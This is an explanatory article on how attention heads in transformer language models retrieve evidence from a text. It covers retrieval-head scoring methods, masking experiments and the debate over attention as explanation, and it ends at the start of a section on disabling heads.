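# How transformer attention heads locate the evidence for an answer

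## What does it mean for an attention head to locate evidence?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most such models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. When a user gives a transformer a document and then a question about it, the evidence for the answer may appear thousands of tokens before the answer begins. The model carries that information forward through attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, using computed weights to select among them. Large models have thousands of heads, and a small share of them seem to do most of the retrieval when a model answers from a text. Research on these heads belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer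 the computations inside trained models.

One made-up expenses rule will serve as the example throughout:

> Staff may claim travel costs, except for trips under 20 kilometres, if they apply within 30 days. Can Ana claim for a 12-kilometre trip?

The answer is no. If "even" replaced "except", the answer would be yes, provided that Ana is on the staff and applies in time. The evidence span is the set of tokens that carry the information needed for the answer. Here it consists of the phrase "except for trips under 20 kilometres" and the "may claim" that it limits. A model that picked up only that staff can claim travel costs would get Ana's case wrong.

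### From the text to the answer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while long words and numbers are often split. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting the heads of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, gives the examples of "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability", and 1776, which becomes "1" and "776". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

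From here on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Both the heads and the feed-forward network read the stream and add their results back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

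After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. If "No" has a higher logit than "Yes" after Ana's question, the model will more probably begin its answer with "No". It then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. (The original transformer had a separate encoder for the source sentence. Most modern language models have dropped it, hence the name "decoder-only".)

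Of these parts, only the heads move information between positions (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). A feed-forward network at the final question mark can use only the information already at that position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the limit with a "zero-layer" model, which turns a token into a vector and the vector directly into logits. It can learn at most which tokens tend to follow which, so after a question mark it would make the same prediction whatever the expenses rule was. Real models have many heads. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 in 32 layers, and the 405B version has 16,128 in 126.

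A causal mask restricts where a head can read by letting each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a token in training could read the token that the model is supposed to predict.

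The mask prevents the words before "except" from attending to it, so the vectors at "Staff may claim travel costs" are identical in the "except" and "even" versions of the expenses rule. They represent an unqualified permission, and no later layer can revise them to reflect the exception. Because the question follows the rule, the vectors throughout the rule are also the same whether Ana travelled 12 kilometres or 200. The model can therefore compare 12 with 20 only at "12" or after it, using information that heads have carried forward.

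### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Loosely, the query describes what a position needs, the key describes what a position has on offer, and the value is what a position hands over when a head reads it. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

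$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $d_k$, the head dimension, is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in the original transformer). The operation is a softmax: it exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ looks like a detail, but training depends on it. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, and the gradients from which the model learns then become very small.

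The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, passed through an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step as joining the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two forms are equivalent, so each head makes a separate contribution to the sum. This makes it reasonable to study heads one at a time.

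They also showed that a head's work splits into two parts. The QK circuit decides where the head reads, and it depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. The OV circuit decides what the head writes into the stream after reading a token. Its value and output matrices act together as $W_O W_V$, so two positions that attend equally to the same source token receive the same thing from it. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record all its attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. In the small attention-only models they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because where each head reads is now fixed.

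The formulas above leave out normalisation steps and the information about word order that most models feed into the scores. Some recent models also use softmax attention in only a minority of their layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it in every fourth layer, according to Raschka in *hybrid attention*, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same ratio for another model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. The other layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state and produce no softmax weights over individual tokens for a researcher to inspect.

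### One head, with invented numbers

Suppose a head with $d_k = 64$ can attend from the final question mark to only five tokens, which keeps the sums short. One is the marker that many models place at the start of a text. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Token | Query–key product | Divided by √64 = 8 | Attention weight | Push towards "No" over "Yes" at full weight | Push × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
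| start marker | 16 | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| except | 32 | 4 | 0.59 | +3 | +1.77 |
| under | 8 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 24 | 3 | 0.22 | +1 | +0.22 |
| 12 | 16 | 2 | 0.08 | −0.5 | −0.04 |

The exponentials of the scaled scores are 7.4, 54.6, 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, which sum to 92.2. The weight on "except" is 54.6 divided by 92.2, or 0.59. Without the division by 8, it would have been 0.9997, leaving almost no weight for the other tokens.

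The fifth column represents the OV circuit. It shows how much each token's value, after passing through the output matrix and the unembedding, would raise the logit of "No" relative to "Yes" if the head attended only to that token. The head adds one blended vector at the question mark, and that vector's direct effect is the sum of the last column, a logit difference of 1.95 in favour of "No". If nothing else in the model contributed, "No" would be about seven times as probable as "Yes". In a real model, thousands of other heads also contribute, and later layers transform this head's output.

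If "even" replaces "except" and the query–key products stay the same, the attention weights do not change. But if the value at "even" pushes the logit difference by −2, where "except" pushed it by +3, the total becomes −1.00 and the head pushes the answer towards "Yes". The head's contribution to the answer has reversed, although a picture of its attention weights would look the same.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the same gap with two heads that read the phrase "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". The first gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing relevant to "Yuki". The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention would put the first above the second, even though only the second helps produce the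 answer. A head helps retrieve an answer only when its QK circuit selects the right place and its OV circuit writes something useful from it.

The table oversimplifies the expenses rule by treating "except" as if that position held the whole exception. The mask prevents the vector at "except" from including information from "under 20 kilometres", which comes later. A real head might get more from a later token, such as "kilometres" or the comma after it, where earlier layers could have combined information from the whole clause. The word that receives a high attention weight can therefore be a poor guide to the information the head reads there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues traced a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into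 the stream at "a", and the later head was responding to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Induction heads, attention sinks and the needle test

The best-understood example of heads working together is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where such heads promote "sat on the mat". In the small models where the mechanism is clearest, it takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it. The second can then find a position whose preceding token matches the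 current one. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, to rule out heads that merely favour plausible words.

The match need not be exact. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a poem, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches on the shared vowel sound, while its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's does.

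Induction can also go wrong on Ana's question. If the policy document contained a solved case, "Can Ben claim for a 30-kilometre trip? Yes", an induction head at the final question mark could find the earlier question mark and copy the "Yes" that follows it. The head would be attending to text that looks relevant, but pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

Most heads have nothing to retrieve at most positions, but the softmax still forces their attention weights to sum to 1. Much of that weight goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured an average of 46.7% of all attention going to the first token in a standard model, and Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% in Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. Barbero and colleagues also examined a head in Google's Gemma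 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker's value vector is the smallest of those they plotted, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends there.

They argue that this idling is useful because it stops deep models from blending all their tokens together. Sinks can be avoided, however. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets a head scale down its own output, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%. Sinks matter to the search for evidence because they show that a head can give a token a large attention weight while transferring almost no information from it.

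To study retrieval, researchers need texts in which they know where the evidence is. They usually use the needle test, which hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and then asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needles such as a tip that visitors to San Francisco should eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They placed each needle at ten positions in texts of twenty lengths, and checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a secret passphrase of five random letters and digits, which the model could not have learned in training and has almost no chance of guessing.

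A longer text makes it harder for a head to keep a high weight on the evidence, because every added token increases the sum of exponentials that each weight is divided by. If we add 1,000 irrelevant tokens to the invented example, each with a scaled score of 0, each adds 1 to that sum, which rises from 92 to 1,092. The weight on "except" falls from 0.59 to 0.05, although its score hasn't changed. To keep a high weight on the evidence in a long text, a head has to score it far above everything else.

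Strong models do so well on the basic needle test that it no longer separates them, as Rizwan and colleagues note. *HISA* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval by the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 at every needle position and text length in its tests. The needle test is now more useful for finding heads in a controlled setting than for measuring how good a model is.

### Attending, causing and being right

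Saying that a head "located the evidence" can mean that the head attends to the evidence, that the head causes the answer, or, more loosely, that the model got the answer right by reading. Researchers can check the first by recording attention weights, once they agree on a threshold for what counts as attending. To check the second, they need to intervene, for example by disabling the head or patching in its activity from another run, and see whether the answer changes. To check the third, they only need to compare the model's answer with the correct one, but that comparison alone doesn't show what any head did.

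The expenses rule shows that attention to the evidence, influence on the answer and a correct answer do not always occur together. A head may put most of its weight on "except" and write nothing that affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". Another head may attend to "may claim" and make "Yes" much more likely, causing a wrong answer because it missed the exception, even though it attended to part of the evidence span. A model may also answer "No" correctly when no head has attended to the exception. With only two plausible answers, a blind guess is right half the time, and a model that leans towards refusing expenses claims would do better. Replacing "except" with "even" partly addresses this problem, because a model that ignores the clause should give the same answer to both versions. If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the word made a difference, but the change does not show which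 heads carried its effect.

Sometimes the claims do agree. Wu and colleagues describe a failed needle test in which the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of a sandwich in the park. The retrieval heads, their name for the heads that normally attend to the needle, were attending to the first tokens of the text. We would expect this if those heads supply the answer, but the example alone shows only a correlation, since something earlier in the model could have disrupted both the heads and the answer.

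Needle tests of this kind also make the first two claims look more closely related than they are. The needle contains the answer's words, so a head that attends to "sandwich" and copies it will raise the logit of "sandwich". As Gema and colleagues point out, attention and influence then usually coincide. The model can't answer Ana's question by copying, because the word "no" doesn't appear in the rule. Some part of the model has to produce it from an exception, a threshold and a distance.

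## Which heads attend to the evidence?

To find a model's retrieval heads, researchers rank all its heads by how much they attend to a known evidence span. They have to decide when to measure attention, since a head can attend to the evidence while the model processes the question or while it writes the answer. They also have to decide what counts as attending, and two sensible criteria can pick mostly different heads in the same model.

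### Counting copied tokens

Wu and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2024, look while the model writes. Each time it generates a token, they check which earlier token has the head's largest attention weight. The head gets credit for a copy if that earlier token lies inside the needle and is the same as the token the model is generating. The retrieval score for one test is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

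Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each of its ten words is one token, and the model repeats the whole phrase. One head puts its largest weight on "sandwich" when the model writes "sandwich", and does the same for "Dolores" and "Park". At the other seven steps, its largest weight goes to the start marker. The head has copied three of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.3.

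Only the position of a head's largest weight matters. A head that gives "Dolores" a weight of 0.06 gets full credit if no other token receives more. It would get none if it gave "Dolores" 0.40 and the start marker 0.45. The score also depends on how the model words its answer. If the model writes just "eat a sandwich", no head can score above 0.3.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three sets of needles and filler texts of between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. They describe this as copying in at least 10% of tests, but a head that copies a single token of a ten-token needle in every test also averages 0.1.

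In models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, 3 to 6% of heads passed Wu and colleagues' threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45 and 73% never copied a needle token. The remaining quarter to a half copied occasionally but scored below the threshold. The number of heads that count as "retrieval heads" therefore depends on the threshold. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of score with a threshold of 0.01, which includes heads that Wu and colleagues would have excluded.

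Small changes to the procedure also affect the results. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* uses a quicker version that checks where each head's attention peaks in a single pass. The number of heads scoring above 0.1 in the open model OLMo ranged from 81 to 95, depending on the set of test texts. The quick scores also correlated only moderately (0.54) with a stricter measure of attention from the answer back to the needle, so many heads would rank differently under the two measures.

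### Related models share their heads

When developers train a model further, mostly the same heads remain retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of corresponding heads in related models and found correlations of 0.84 between Llama 2 7B and a version with a longer context, 0.87 between Qwen1.5 14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model that Mistral presumably built from it. Llama 2 7B already had retrieval heads before any long-context training, so they seem to form in pretraining, and later training makes use of them.

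The correlations between families were close to zero. This is weak evidence about whether the families retrieve in different ways, because head 19 of layer 16 in one model has no special relation to the head in the same position in a separately trained model. We would expect no correlation even if both models had the same kinds of heads.

### What happened when they masked the heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones and reran the needle test. In the long-context Llama 2 7B, masking the top 20 heads (about 2% of the total) left accuracy at 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after masking 20 random heads. Accuracy fell below 50% once they masked more than 50 retrieval heads.

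They saw three types of error:

- **Incomplete retrieval:** the model returns part of the needle, for instance going to Dolores Park on a sunny day, but without the sandwich.
- **Hallucination:** it makes up an answer, as when it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Wrong extraction:** it returns irrelevant text from elsewhere in the document.

Incomplete answers typically began when the researchers masked heads with scores above 0.4, apparently because the remaining weaker heads could recover only fragments. Hallucinations became more frequent as they masked more heads. For a question like Ana's, an incomplete answer could be worse than an obvious hallucination, because a model that retrieves "may claim" without the exception would give a plausible but wrong answer.

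The same heads matter outside the needle test. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, which Mistral 7B Instruct could not have seen in training, and scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. They report drops of 9.2 and 23.1 from masking 50 and 100 retrieval heads. Those figures use random masking as the baseline:

| Heads masked | Retrieval heads: F1 | Random heads: F1 | Drop against random masking | Drop against the unmasked model (55.7) |
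|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 23.4 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters here, since masking random heads barely changed the score. It matters much more for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model reasons step by step. Masking 100 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 45.1 to 2.0, but masking 100 random heads also reduced it to 21.3. More than half of the first loss could therefore come from removing that many heads of any kind. Random sets also vary in how much harm they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HeadMem* (2026) traces the damage from the most harmful sets to single critical heads that they happened to contain.

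One GSM8K failure resembles the loss of a qualifying clause. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so the correct answer is 540 metres. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model ignored part of that condition, invented a schedule of six sessions with one sprint each, and answered 360, which is the correct total for that schedule.

### From the question to the evidence

The copy-paste score can't identify the heads that matter for Ana's question, because the model can't copy its answer from the rule. Even if a head attended closely to the exception, its score wouldn't increase unless the model then quoted the rule.

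Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, look earlier, while the model reads the question. For each question token, they add up the attention weights that a head gives to all the tokens in the evidence, and then average over the question. With $Q$ for the question's positions, $E$ for the evidence positions and $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, a head's score on one example is

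$$u = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in E} \alpha_{ij}$$

They then average $u$ over the examples and select the heads with the highest scores, which they call QRHeads. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and the researchers need to know only which passage holds the evidence. The score also uses the size of each attention weight, so a head that splits its attention between the evidence and the start marker still gets credit for the share on the evidence.

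They also changed the test material, using 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, instead of needles in unrelated text. The irrelevant passages in LongMemEval look much more like the relevant one, so a head that only detects out-of-place sentences should do worse.

The new criterion picks mostly different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring QRHeads are also among the 32 highest-scoring heads under the copy-paste criterion. When Zhang and colleagues masked the 32 QRHeads, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copy-paste heads did much less damage, even though they were chosen using the needle test. In Qwen2.5 7B, masking 16 QRHeads did clearly more damage than masking 16 copy-paste heads, but the difference was smaller with 32.

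To separate the effect of the score from that of the material, they used each set of heads to rank passages by relevance and measured recall, the share of relevant passages that came near the top:

| How the heads were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Question-to-evidence score, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Question-to-evidence score, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

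Changing the score accounts for about half of the improvement in Llama and nearly three quarters in Qwen. But the comparison favours the new score, because the ranking uses attention from the question to each passage. It shows that these heads are good at pointing to relevant passages, but not that the model relies on them more when it answers. The masking experiment is better evidence for that.

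The selection is fairly stable. Across three separate samples of 128 questions from another dataset, any two lists of the top 64 heads shared 50 to 57 heads. Heads selected using texts of 32,000 tokens also ranked passages in 128,000-token texts almost as well as heads selected at the longer length.

### Subtracting the attention that any question would attract

A head may attend to the evidence for reasons unrelated to the question. It may favour the beginning of the text, commas, or sentences with numbers in them. If the evidence has one of those features, the head gets a high question-to-evidence score even though it didn't use the question to locate the evidence.

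*Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) handles this problem in document ranking by measuring attention again with the question replaced by "N/A" and subtracting the result. This leaves the attention that depends on the question. The subtracted attention falls heavily on meaningless tokens such as punctuation. Zhang and colleagues use the same subtraction when their heads rank passages, but not when they score heads to select them.

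Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, moved the subtraction into the selection of heads. They were studying models that read images as well as text, where a copy-paste score may not apply because the evidence can be a photograph with no words to copy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, extended the method to speech and video. Both average the difference over $N$ examples:

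$$s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( u_n - u_n^{\varnothing} \right)$$

Here $u_n$ is the question-to-evidence score on example $n$, and $u_n^{\varnothing}$ is the score on the same text with "N/A" in place of the question.

As an invented example, suppose one head gives the evidence span a total weight of 0.30, averaged over the tokens of Ana's question, and another gives it 0.18. The uncorrected score ranks the first head higher. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.02 when "N/A" replaces the question, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.05 and 0.16, so the second head now ranks higher. Most of the first head's attention to the evidence did not depend on Ana's question. A head's corrected score is negative if it attends to the evidence less with the real question than with "N/A".

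Both teams take the top 5% of heads. That rule would select 5% of heads in any model, so the number selected is not evidence that retrieval heads are rare. The uneven spread of scores is better evidence. Across six models, Li and colleagues found that 4.4 to 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score, though the other half was spread over the rest of the model.

The corrected score also supports the earlier finding that later training largely keeps these heads. Of the 58 top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, 46 were already top heads in its text-only predecessor. But the top heads change with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, only 71% of the top heads for text needles were the same as at 8,000. The heads that drop out of the top group still matter, since masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced text retrieval to 9.1% in texts of over 100,000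 tokens.

Li and colleagues also found that masking heads throughout did much more damage than masking them only while the model wrote its answer. Some of the retrieval must therefore happen before the answer begins, a stage the copy-paste criterion does not cover.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads selected depend on the form of the evidence. They put a six-digit number into a video, either spoken aloud or shown on a banner for one second, and asked models for the secret number. In eight models, 69 to 83% of the top heads were the same for both versions. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, disabling the top 5% of heads reduced accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 96.9%. This control is stricter than choosing heads at random from the whole model, since some layers may matter more than others regardless of what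 their heads attend to.

Even with the subtraction, all these criteria measure where a head reads, so they can miss heads that matter mainly for what they write, as Gema and colleagues point out.

### A set that changes from token to token

All the scores so far are averages over many tests, and they produce one fixed list of heads per model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the copy-paste criterion to one generated token at a time. A head is active at a step if its largest attention weight falls on a needle token that matches the token the model is about to write. The needle gives a "magic word", a long random string that the model has to reproduce exactly.

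In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at an average step, but 238 were active at least once. The set of active heads changed quickly. Lin and colleagues measure the overlap between consecutive steps by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads active at both steps divided by the number active at one or more of them. It averaged 0.28, which for two sets of 13 would mean about 6 heads in common.

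Wu and colleagues had also called retrieval heads "dynamically activated", but they mainly meant that activation varied from one text to another. They counted how often a head copied at least one needle token in a test. In every test, 12 heads did so in the long-context Llama 2 7B and 36 did in Yi 6B. They also found that some heads followed a whole sentence while others responded only to a phrase such as "in Dolores Park". The older and newer findings are consistent, since a head that copies only one needle token in every test is always active by the older measure but inactive at most steps by the newer one.

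Lin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the active heads do not just rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool. They compared the active heads at each step with the top 20, 50 and 100 heads on a fixed list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jaccard similarity fell from 0.35 to 0.21 to 0.12 as the list grew. They conclude that even the longer lists leave out most of the active heads.

Their numbers suggest the opposite. If 13 heads are active and all of them are among the top 100, the Jaccard similarity is 13 divided by 100, or 0.13. It cannot be higher, because the other 87 heads on the list count against it. The average similarity for the top 100 comes close to this ceiling in every model they tested:

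| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Similarity to the fixed top 100 | Highest possible similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.97 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.1236 | 0.1297 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.69 | 149 of 672 | 0.0964 | 0.0969 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.18 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.1799 | 0.2018 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.20 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.0612 | 0.0620 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 176 of 768 | 0.0606 | 0.0613 |

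The last column is the average number of active heads divided by 100. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, about 90% or more of the heads active at a typical step were on the fixed list of 100. A list of 20 would cover about two thirds of them in Llama 3.1 8B. So a short fixed list misses heads that matter at particular steps, but most of the 238 must be active only rarely. This is closer to rotation within a pool of about 100 heads than Lin and colleagues allow.

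Their masking experiment shows how much the heads active at each step matter. At each step, they had the model generate a token, identified the active heads, masked them and had the model generate the token again. This nearly destroyed performance on the needle test and did far more harm than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. When the researchers masked five or more active heads, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became active in their place. These compensated only partly, and accuracy still fell to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

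The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers pick the active heads using the token the model is about to write, then mask exactly the heads that point to that token. They don't use this information for the fixed list. We would expect masking the tailored set to do more damage even if the heads were otherwise interchangeable.

For multi-hop questions, whose answers need several pieces of evidence, Lin and colleagues scored heads by the share of their attention that goes to the supporting facts, rather than by copying, and left out attention sinks and nearby tokens. They then trained a small network to predict the most active heads from the model's internal state, and showed the model only the passages those heads attended to. With five heads predicted each time, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.559, against 0.510 with five fixed heads. In Llama 3.2 3B the fixed heads did better, 0.539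 against 0.499, and in the other three models the gap was under 0.02. With ten heads, the scores in Llama 3.1 8B were closer, at 0.388 for predicted heads, 0.377 for fixed heads and 0.381 for random heads. Predicting the active heads seems to have some practical value, but not reliably.

### The last token of the question

*QRAE* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for selecting useful search results for agents that answer questions by searching repeatedly. To choose heads, the researchers take 100 texts that contain the correct answer and measure each head's attention from the last token of the question to the answer's tokens, just before the model starts to write. In DeepDiver-7B, a model built for such searches, two heads stand out, and the same two rank highest on two other datasets. Neither is among the ten best heads that the QRHead method finds in that model.

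A QRHead can score well by attending from anywhere in the question to any part of the relevant passage, while a QRAE head has to attend from the last token to the answer itself. When Tan and colleagues used each pair of heads to tell useful search results from useless ones, their own pair did better, with an AUC of 83.2 against 68.3 (50 is chance). But they used their own scoring rule for both pairs, and it may suit their heads. Unlike the QRHead method, their method of selecting heads also needs the answer to appear in the text, so it would have nothing to mark in Ana's expenses rule.

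Unlike the others, their scoring rule rewards breadth. After selecting the heads, they subtract the attention that each search result receives without the question, then calculate the entropy of what remains, which is higher when attention spreads over more tokens. They reason that real evidence usually has several parts, such as a name, a value and a qualifier, while an accidental match often produces a single spike. Summing the attention instead lowered the AUC from 83.2 to 75.0. On the expenses rule, a sum would give full credit to a head that attended to "claim" but not to the exception. An entropy score would not, although it could still reward attention that spread over the wrong words.

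### Hybrid and sparse-attention models

Tan and colleagues also applied their method to OpenResearcher-30B, a hybrid model that combines attention with Mamba layers, and found its three evidence heads in the full-attention layers. The method relies on attention weights, so it could not have found any in the Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size state instead. Similarly, Li and colleagues searched only the layers of Gemma 3 that can attend to the whole text. To learn whether the layers left out of these searches also retrieve, researchers have to disable one kind of layer and test what the model can still do.

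In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in three hybrid models, two versions of RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Accuracy on a needle-in-a-haystack test was zero with all attention off, even when the text and question were repeated. Retrieval stayed near perfect when they left on only the heads with the most concentrated attention, about 15% of the total. The models' fixed-size recurrent state evidently could not replace attention on this task, though the test demands exact recall, where such a state should be weakest.

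Blocking the smaller RecurrentGemma's attention to the needle only while it wrote its answer cut accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%, but blocking it only while the model read the prompt did no harm. A model that copies a needle can fetch each word as it writes. We would expect the reverse result if the important reading took place during the question, which suggests that the best moment to look for retrieval heads depends on the model and the task.

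*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) keeps the 20 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B that matter most for looking up values in a list and converts the other 492 into state-space heads, which work with a fixed-size state. In the resulting model, 11 of the 20 attention heads but only 5 of the 492 converted heads were critical, meaning that removing any one of them pushed accuracy below 0.7. Most of the important heads in the original model were in layers 8 to 10. *HydraHead* (2026) finds them scattered across the layers of Qwen3 1.7B, where disabling about 1% of the 448 heads made needle-in-a-haystack accuracy collapse. Keeping or removing attention a whole layer at a time would therefore keep many heads that do no retrieval or lose some that do.

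Sparse-attention models have two sets of heads that could locate evidence. A group of small auxiliary heads, called the indexer, first scores the earlier tokens with little compute, and the main heads then attend only to the tokens that score highest. In OpenPangu-2.0-Flash, a model with 92 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found the strongest attention to the answer in five of the main heads, all in layers 36 to 45, and not in the indexer. The main heads still cannot attend to evidence that the indexer has left out.

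## How do researchers test whether a head causes the answer?

A retrieval score measures where a head reads, but it does not show that the answer depends on that head. To test that, researchers have to intervene in the model, as Wu and colleagues did when they masked retrieval heads. The meaning of the result depends on what they remove and what they put in its place.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

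In the 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations, for example in a heat map meant to show which words in a film review had made the model call it negative. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer added on top. The weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that led to the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

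Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights to zero. According to *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), they often had to zero out a large number of weights before the prediction changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without training a model that would produce them. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation does not refute the first. Some of the datasets were poor tests because the models hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to attend differently but predict the same, the new weights were usually less useful for classifying the text. A simple classifier that judged film reviews word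 by word scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones.

The recurrent networks probably caused part of the problem, because they mix each word's information into its neighbours before the attention layer. On film reviews, attention's correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37 in these networks and about 0.65 in a simpler model without the mixing. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so the problem applies to them too.

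*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers then turned to removing heads. In an early study of BERT, a transformer with 144 heads, Michel and colleagues could remove most heads one at a time with little loss in performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

### Disabling a head

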